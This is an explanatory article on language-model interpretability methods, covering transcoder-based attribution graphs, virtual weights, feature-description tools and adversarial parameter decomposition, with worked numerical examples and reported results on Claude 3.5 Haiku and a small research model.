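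Jane Street's puzzle shows why the history of the weights can matter. Someone who treated MD5 as random would estimate that a text has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸, of producing a 1. But if the texts are pairs of words from a list of 100,000 that includes "bitter" and "lesson", there are 10 billion pairs and at least one of them works, so the true chance is at least one in 10 billion. The estimate is far too low because Jane Street computed the stored hash from a phrase it had chosen, rather than picking the hash at random. Someone could learn this from a record of how Jane Street made the network, but not from the 16 stored bytes. Wu and colleagues likewise think that estimates for trained or deliberately designed networks will probably require the training record or details of the selection process, as well as the finished weights.

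The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Such descriptions exist for numbers drawn from a bell curve and for the possible positions in a board game, but nobody has one for the texts that people will send to a language model. Wu and colleagues list this as another open problem. For now, developers who want to know how a language model behaves on ordinary text have to run it on examples.

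## Tracing a single prompt through a language model

Running a language model on one sentence takes little compute, but the recorded activations are hard to interpret, partly because most neurons are polysemantic. The main runtime method for large models is to translate the activations into features, then trace how the features affected each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which produces an attribution graph showing how features active on one prompt influenced each other and the next token.

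### Learning features from recordings

Researchers can get a list of features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point in the network. Then they train a second network to copy each recorded vector x by way of a much longer list of numbers, a, most of which are zero:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)  
x̂ = W_dec a + c

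Each number in a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A common form of the training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first part measures the error in the copy. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets how heavily. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by combining tiny strengths with long directions.

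Suppose the activation vector (2, 2) comes up often and λ is 0.1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can copy it exactly with two features of strength 2, for a penalty of 0.4. A dictionary with the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only one feature, of strength 2.83, for a penalty of 0.28. Training therefore favours the diagonal. The features an SAE learns depend on which activations are common in the recordings, and may also vary with its size and random start.

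In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reported that an SAE had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. But an SAE only describes the activations at one point, not how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to reproduce the layer's output, again with few active features. It replaces the layer's calculation, including the nonlinear part that made MLP layers hard to read from their weights.

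Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the real output of the MLP there, the transcoder computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))  
ŷ(ℓ) = Σ(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The training loss is

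loss = Σ(ℓ) ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ(ℓ) Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

where dᵢ is all of a feature's output directions joined into one vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoders for a small research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

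| Model | Features | Training tokens | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 3 billion | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% |

### Building the graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

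Errors in early layers grow in later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version for each prompt they study, called a *local replacement model*:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors that its normalisation steps use to rescale the residual stream.
2. They fix both at the recorded values.
3. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
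4. At each layer and position, they add an error term, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.

The local model's output matches the original's exactly only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, the direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ. Here aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt, and wₛₜ sums the contributions of every route from the output directions of s to the input direction of t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The influences on t add up to its total input. Suppose one feature has strength 4 and a link of 0.5 to t, another has strength 3 and a link of 0.4, and an error term adds 0.3. The total is 2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. If the threshold is 2, t is active with strength 3.5,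 and about 9% of that strength comes from the error term.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program follows all the paths to the output and keeps the parts that influence it most, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of connections by a factor of about 500. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group, mostly by looking at texts that activate its features.

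### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The answer alone can't show whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a similar sentence. The graph has these main steps:

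1. Features for "Dallas" activate features related to Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate a group that favours naming a capital, labelled "say a capital".
3. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group.
4. All three of these groups raise the score of the token "Austin".

"Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", which provides a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The labels leave out a lot of detail. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas.

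The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

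The researchers also replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is strong evidence that the features carry information about the state and that the model uses it to find the capital. Similar swaps worked with other places, though the features for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

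### What the graph leaves unexplained

This was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues subjectively estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one reason for failure. They feed into other parts of the graph but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on the important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the scores were 0.80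 and 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

Error terms can make up much more of the graph when a prompt is unusual. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

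Fixing the attention patterns causes a different failure, because the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. Elhage and colleagues had already worked out that step for induction heads, so the newer method explains less about this behaviour than the earlier one.

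Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature was active on the text after "(B)", but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. Further investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they affect the answer, but the rest of the explanation is conjecture. Explaining attention would require considering pairs of features, one at each position. With 200 active features at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs for every attention head.

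Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, so a graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

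### Links that don't depend on the prompt

Part of each connection in the graph is the same for every prompt. If feature s writes to the residual stream and feature t reads it directly at a later layer, the link between them is

Vₛₜ = (sum of the output directions of s before t) · (input direction of t)

The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the dot product of s's summed output direction and t's input direction. If these directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5), the weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. On a prompt where s has strength 3, it adds 3 to the input of t by this route. Attention may add more, but that amount changes with the attention pattern.

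In principle, the virtual weights could map the whole replacement model without a new run for each prompt. This is difficult because superposition creates interference weights, which are links that serve no purpose. Nearly every pair of features has some link, including pairs that never occur together.

The number of features makes this worse. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, on a scale where identical directions score 1. With 10 million features, about 8,000 unrelated ones would overlap with a given input direction by more than 0.1, and a useful link of 0.1 would be hard to tell apart from them. Real features aren't random, but when Ameisen and colleagues ranked the links of a feature that favours naming a game, many of the strongest led to features with no clear relation to games.

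They also checked 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of those pairs might be active together in other text.

An attribution graph largely avoids the problem because an inactive feature has strength 0, and 0 times any link is 0. To get a similar benefit across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues adjust each link by how strongly its two features are active together:

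adjusted link = Vₛₜ × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Suppose t is active on ten tokens, with strength 2 each time. Source A has a link of 0.9 to t but is never active when t is, so its adjusted link is 0. Source B has a link of only 0.1 but is active with strength 3 on eight of the ten tokens. Its adjusted link is 0.1 × 48/20 = 0.24, so it ranks above A. For the game feature, ranking links this way removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

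The adjusted ranking can depend more on the text than on the weights. A source with a link of only 0.05 would get 0.25, slightly more than B, if it had strength 5 on all ten tokens. The adjustment can also hide suppression. If source A's link were −0.9, A might be the reason t is never active alongside it, but the adjusted link would still be 0.

Limiting the analysis to a narrow subject works better. Ameisen and colleagues studied the Claude 3.5 Haiku features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For 36 + 59, the model computes the last digit along one path and estimates the size of the answer along others. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 connects to features for sums ending in 5, and this connection is the same in every problem.

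The model needs such a feature as an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of inputs, because a single feature that only adds up its inputs can't recognise a particular sum, such as 5. If a feature with a threshold of zero is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because its combined input is the same for both pairs of problems. Neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5.

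Interventions supported the separate routes. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit stayed the same. The changes in the ones digit were harder to explain. The model may have reached 98 by adding 9 to 9 in the ones place, but when the researchers suppressed the 9 in 59, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

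### Describing features from their weights

*Circuit Insights* tests whether static links can also show what a feature responds to. Its WeightLens method works on transcoders for three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B:

1. It multiplies the feature's input direction by the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens with unusually strong links.
2. It multiplies the same input direction by the output directions of features in earlier layers. When a link is unusually strong, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates too.
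3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

The method doesn't need a collection of text, but its last step still requires running the model. *Circuit Insights* assumes that only links much stronger than most others are meaningful, and that these links tend to hold across contexts.

The main example is the Gemma feature that responds to forms of the word "all", despite its misleading links to "Penh" and "Gaulle". The researchers compared its static links with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong links from earlier features appeared in both. One of these earlier features added 8.03 to the input of the "all" feature and received 60.67 from the embedding of "all". The static links between features were therefore a good guide for this one feature on this one prompt, but the researchers say they can't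 guarantee that the same links appear in every context.

Other examples are less favourable. One feature is active on code that uses a plotting library, and it has a strong link from a feature for words such as "plots". But "plots" alone doesn't activate it, though the word "receptor" does, so we can't tell from the weights whether the link matters. Another feature responds to insects that live on plants and has a strong link from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions.

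WeightLens found tokens that passed the last step for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. A language model rated the WeightLens descriptions at least as clear as older descriptions based on activating texts. The older descriptions were better at covering everything that activates a feature, but they were also poor for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

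For features that depend on context, *Circuit Insights* offers a second tool, CircuitLens, which runs the model and traces which earlier words contributed to a feature's activation through attention. One feature was active on a puzzling variety of words, but the earlier words contributing to it included "the", "this" and "former", which suggested that it responds to things the text has already mentioned.

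### A copy may work differently

Attribution graphs and virtual weights between transcoder features both describe a substitute for the original model. A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers, but it could compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a perfect match on the training text would not rule this out, since the transcoder and the original layers might behave differently on other text.

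They also describe a possible case in which a prompt asks for the country of Copenhagen. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which also interact with features for Denmark. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model relies on those interactions between the Copenhagen and Denmark features, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

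Researchers answer this objection by changing the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow, as in the Dallas experiments. Ameisen and colleagues did this more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed exactly.

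Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so the direct effect on the next feature is almost bound to match. Later effects are more informative. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will weaken B nearly automatically, but it will weaken C only if the original model works that way too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the change to "Sacramento".

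Longer chains are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. To change an answer, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their usual strength, not just to zero. This suggests that other parts of the model had some of the same effects as those features.

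Testing where a feature matters can be more demanding than testing whether it matters. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green" at different positions. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break, as the graph had suggested. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

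The evidence is stronger for the broad steps in the published examples than for individual connections. We can infer less from it about other prompts, because the researchers chose examples where the method had worked.

### Wider use and the next obstacle

Outside researchers can now make these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a library developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski and released by Anthropic. For models that already have transcoders, it calculates the direct effects between tokens, features, error terms and outputs. It also lets users set a feature to any value and observe the result. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a task where a model has to name a year later than a given one. Other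 researchers had already worked out part of how a model does this, so Goodfire could compare its graphs with their findings.

Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a model of 2 billion parameters takes about 210 hours on a single H100, a chip for AI computation. They estimate about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features and a model of 9 billion parameters. Researchers can then reuse the trained transcoder for every prompt they trace.

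It is still difficult to go from tracing single prompts to mapping the whole model, because researchers can't tell interference weights from useful ones by size alone. Better filtering wouldn't show whether the substitute model works like the original. This is one reason other researchers divide up the original model's weights instead.

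## Splitting a language model's weights by what each input uses

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts, each of which should do one identifiable job. It describes the original weights, not a trained substitute such as a transcoder. But researchers have to run the model on billions of tokens to find the parts, because the weights alone don't determine how to divide them.

### Two ways to split the same matrix

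A matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves its input unchanged. Many pairs of simpler matrices add up to it. In split A, one part keeps only the first coordinate and the other keeps only the second. In split B, one part replaces both coordinates with their average, and the other replaces each coordinate with its difference from that average.

| Input | Outputs of the two parts in split A | Outputs of the two parts in split B |
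|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) and (0, 0) | (2, 2) and (2, −2) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | (4, 4) and (0, 0) |

Both splits reproduce the matrix exactly, so the better one depends on the inputs the network receives. If it mostly receives inputs such as (4, 0) and (0, 4), split A is better, because each input needs only one part of that split. Split B needs fewer parts for inputs such as (4, 4) and (4, −4).

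Parameter decomposition looks for a way to split the weights so that each input needs as few parts as possible. An input needs a part if removing that part would change the network's output, so which parts it needs depends partly on the later layers. The singular value decomposition that Gentile and colleagues applied to CLIP depends only on the matrix being split. It also can't produce more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which is a drawback if the matrix handles more features than that.

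### From whole networks to single directions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an early version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, and the components add up to the original weights. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network again with only the few components that have the largest estimated effects. Training adjusts the components until the output of this second run matches the original network's, while keeping each component as simple as possible.

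Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three problems with this method. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so a thousand components for a model with 67 million weights would require storing 67 billion numbers. The researcher has to choose in advance how many components each input uses, which nobody knows for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

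Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how much of one direction is in its input and writes that amount along one direction in its output. Storing a subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, instead of about 2.4 million for a full matrix. SPD trains small networks to predict which subcomponents the model can do without on a given input, instead of estimating importance from gradients as APD did. It then checks these predictions by removing random amounts of those subcomponents. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two that were too difficult for APD in practice.

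### Which subcomponents does a token need?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model trained on ordinary text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the subcomponents in a loop:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder: W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ. Given an input x, subcomponent c measures v_c·x and adds that multiple of u_c to the output.
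2. A second network, the predictor, gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. VPD chooses a mask for each subcomponent, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can remove the subcomponent, keep it or weaken it by any amount.
4. It runs the model with every subcomponent multiplied by its mask and compares the predictions with the original model's.
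5. It adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor to bring the two sets of predictions closer while keeping the importances low.

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model should also work without it.

The predictor has eight transformer layers with a width of 2,048, which implies about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model has. It reads the activations entering all 24 of the matrices that VPD divides. Unlike the language model, it can also look ahead in the text. This makes sense because a subcomponent may be needed at one token only because it affects a prediction several tokens later.

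### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler check would set the mask of every unneeded subcomponent to zero and test whether the predictions stay the same. Suppose the correct next token scores 2 points higher than the second-highest token. Subcomponent A adds 5 points to this lead, and subcomponent B subtracts 5.

| A | B | Lead of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 2 |
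| Removed | Removed | 2 |
| Removed | Kept | −3 |
| Kept | Removed | 7 |

Removing both A and B changes nothing, so the simple check would allow both to be rated unimportant. But removing A alone makes the model predict the wrong token. VPD requires the predictions to stay the same under every combination of removals, so the predictor has to rate both as important, unless training finds a different split in which nothing cancels.

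Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every text, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text, and adds one final component to make the total equal the original weights. The predictions would be perfect with only the right component switched on, but the components would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. Switching on some of the others would expose this, because they would interfere with the output.

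The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set does so for a second text, the two sets together should still explain its behaviour on both. Without this property, explanations of single prompts might never combine into an explanation of the whole model.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so VPD picks some masks at random. Others are adversarial, meaning that an optimiser adjusts r step by step to make the predictions as bad as possible. Random masks alone were not enough, because when Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without the adversarial ones, a search could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

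### Five loss terms

The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁·L(adversarial) + β₂·L(random) + β₃·L(importance) + β₄·L(frequency) + β₅·L(remainder)

| Term | What it penalises | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Changed predictions under the worst masks the optimiser finds | No combination of removals matters |
| Random | Changed predictions under random masks | Typical removals don't matter |
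| Importance | High importance values | Each token needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that many tokens need | Each subcomponent does a single job |
| Remainder | The size of Δ | The subcomponents account for nearly all of the weights |

The frequency term discourages a single subcomponent from containing two unrelated mechanisms, which the importance term doesn't do. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some decompositions. Suppose 100 tokens in a batch use a merged subcomponent, 50 for each mechanism. Splitting it in two wouldn't lower the importance term, because the total is 100 either way. The frequency term, however, multiplies each subcomponent's total by log₂(1 + total). The penalty is therefore about 666 for one subcomponent with a total of 100, but about 567 for two with totals of 50, so training favours the split.

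Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mainly because it worked in their experiments, and they say they aren't confident that any of the five terms is the best choice.

### Results on a four-layer model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They then decomposed all its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices. The decomposition took 400,000 training steps and about 13 billion tokens.

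The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of these 9,972, or 2.1%, at each token.

The next table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the remainder. A lower loss is better. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

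| Version | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the remainder matters little. In the fourth row, where only the 205 or so needed subcomponents are active, the loss rises by 0.23, so the model typically gives the correct next token about four-fifths of its original probability. The model keeps most of its ability, but the 12% in the last column shows that the lost part took most of the training to acquire.

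The decomposition does much worse when the masks are chosen adversarially. One test used an optimiser to search for a single set of masks that would spoil the predictions across a batch of 128 texts, changing only what the predictor had rated as unneeded.

| Steps of adversarial search | Difference from the original predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
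| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would differ from the original by at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the search had found supposedly unneeded weights whose removal changed the model's predictions more than replacing the model with uniform guessing would.

Bushnaq and colleagues want better results than this, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Subcomponents that the model isn't really using still push its scores slightly up or down, and these effects normally cancel. But an adversary can remove just the ones that push a score down, so that the remaining effects add up, like the worst-case errors in Gross and colleagues' proofs. The shared masks in the test are meant to prevent this by steering the optimiser towards faults that affect many texts. It is still undecided how much robustness is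 enough, but Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging it by the removals that researchers would realistically want to make.

### Compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with the needed VPD subcomponents. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active units. They counted units in three ways because a VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, while a cross-layer transcoder feature can write to several layers. The result held under all three.

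The comparison was somewhat unfair, since VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. When the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions, VPD's general lead disappeared, but the methods still differed in how well they performed when conditions changed. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace a single layer.

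| Method | Tested as in training | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but did much worse under others. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each MLP layer does. This supports the worry that a substitute can match a model's outputs while working differently.

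VPD was not clearly easier to interpret than ordinary transcoders. In one test, researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to identify the one that doesn't. VPD scored about as well as the transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention as a sum of pairs

VPD divides attention layers as well as MLP layers, which makes it possible to look inside the attention scores that attribution graphs leave fixed. If the query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, an attention score is a sum over pairs of them:

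score from i to j = Σ(pairs) (v_q·xᵢ) · (u_qᵀ R u_k) · (v_k·xⱼ)

Here q is a query subcomponent, k is a key subcomponent, and the u vectors contain only the entries for the head in question. The matrix R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, which is how this model encodes position. The second of the four layers has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, giving 720 pairs to examine.

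Each term in this sum is a pair's *data-dependent interaction strength*, the amount the pair adds to the score for two particular tokens in a particular text. Computing it requires running the model, because xᵢ and xⱼ are activations.

The *static interaction strength* is meant to describe the pair in general. It starts from the middle factor, u_qᵀ R u_k, which depends only on the weights and the distance, and makes two corrections. The first corrects for scale by multiplying each u by the length of its v, because doubling u and halving v leaves a subcomponent unchanged.

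The second correction is for sign. Reversing the signs of both u and v also leaves a subcomponent unchanged, but it reverses the sign of the middle factor. Suppose that factor is −3. If the query subcomponent's measurement of its input is usually −2 and the key subcomponent's is 1, the pair contributes (−2) × (−3) × 1 = 6 and raises attention. If the query measurement is usually 2 instead, the contribution is −6. Which case is typical can't be determined from the two subcomponents alone, so Bushnaq and colleagues use the sign of each subcomponent's average measurement over the tokens where it is needed. They admit that this is a small cheat, since the "static" strength then depends partly on recorded activations.

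They used both strengths to study how the model attends to the previous token. One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to that token, and researchers would usually call it a "previous-token head". VPD gave a different picture:

1. The largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent in the layer are also the most frequently needed. They matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.
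2. Their static interaction strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in several heads as well as the main one.
3. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid them much attention. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on this.
4. On individual prompts, subtracting the pair's data-dependent contribution from the scores also removed the attention to recent tokens.

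The mechanism therefore spans several heads, which someone reading the weights one head at a time could easily miss. The static strengths suggested where to look, and the altered runs confirmed the effect.

Another query subcomponent in the layer shows why the activations matter. It responds strongly to most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually necessary only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is". Its static strength is highest with two key subcomponents that respond to those earlier words. The data-dependent strengths also showed that the mechanism is crude in one respect, since a verb sometimes attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

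### Six subcomponents or 150

After the text "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that supports this prediction. Six were enough when the set only had to work with all the other subcomponents removed, and with those six alone the probability of "her" rose to 90%. The six formed two readable paths, one that carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost" and another that responds to the verb and favours a pronoun.

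The result with six subcomponents was misleading. When an adversary could restore some of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A search for a set that could withstand such attacks kept 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 44% under attack. The six can produce the right word, but they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. However, 150 may be too many, because this adversary worked on a single prompt, where it could exploit the kind of harmless noise that the shared masks are meant to exclude.

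In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this result casts doubt on circuits found without adversarial tests. The same doubt applies to the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, because the search that found them didn't use such tests. However, Gao and colleagues' correct prediction about long lists is separate evidence for one of those circuits.

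Even the larger set is not a full explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues connect the subcomponents in a graph using gradients, which measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt. The gradients don't describe the nonlinear function between the two, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's answer.

### Rewriting an emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. In the third layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but inactive or nearly so on the same character elsewhere. They kept its input direction v, so it would still detect emoticons, and replaced its output direction u with one that makes the token "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

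The new direction was −α times the unit vector for "o", where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative on emoticons. For example, with α = 3 and v·x = −2, the subcomponent adds (−2) × (−3) = 6 units in the direction of "o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to train a small change to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the tokens around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. They say they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them. The experiment is good evidence that they understood this subcomponent, but it doesn't show that hand editing is the better method.

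A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained selected subcomponents of the same model, using the same decomposition. Results improved when it switched to training a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is another small sign that the descriptions can guide changes to a model.

### How faithful is the decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD assumes less about a network than a transcoder does. A transcoder has its own architecture and can learn calculations that the original layers couldn't perform. Any combination of VPD subcomponents is a possible setting of the original model's weights, and all the subcomponents plus the remainder add up exactly to those weights.

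The exact total is weak evidence on its own, because both splits of the small matrix above were exact too. The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that the predictor correctly identifies which subcomponents the model needs at each token. The stable results in the transcoder comparison, the attention experiments and the emoticon edit support this claim, but the longer adversarial searches show that the predictor can be badly wrong about combinations of subcomponents.

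Dividing the weights also does not by itself explain the computation. VPD favours short descriptions of the weights each token needs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a proxy for a short description of the computation itself. The MLP's nonlinear functions lie between the matrices, and the researchers so far have only preliminary results on how subcomponents interact there.

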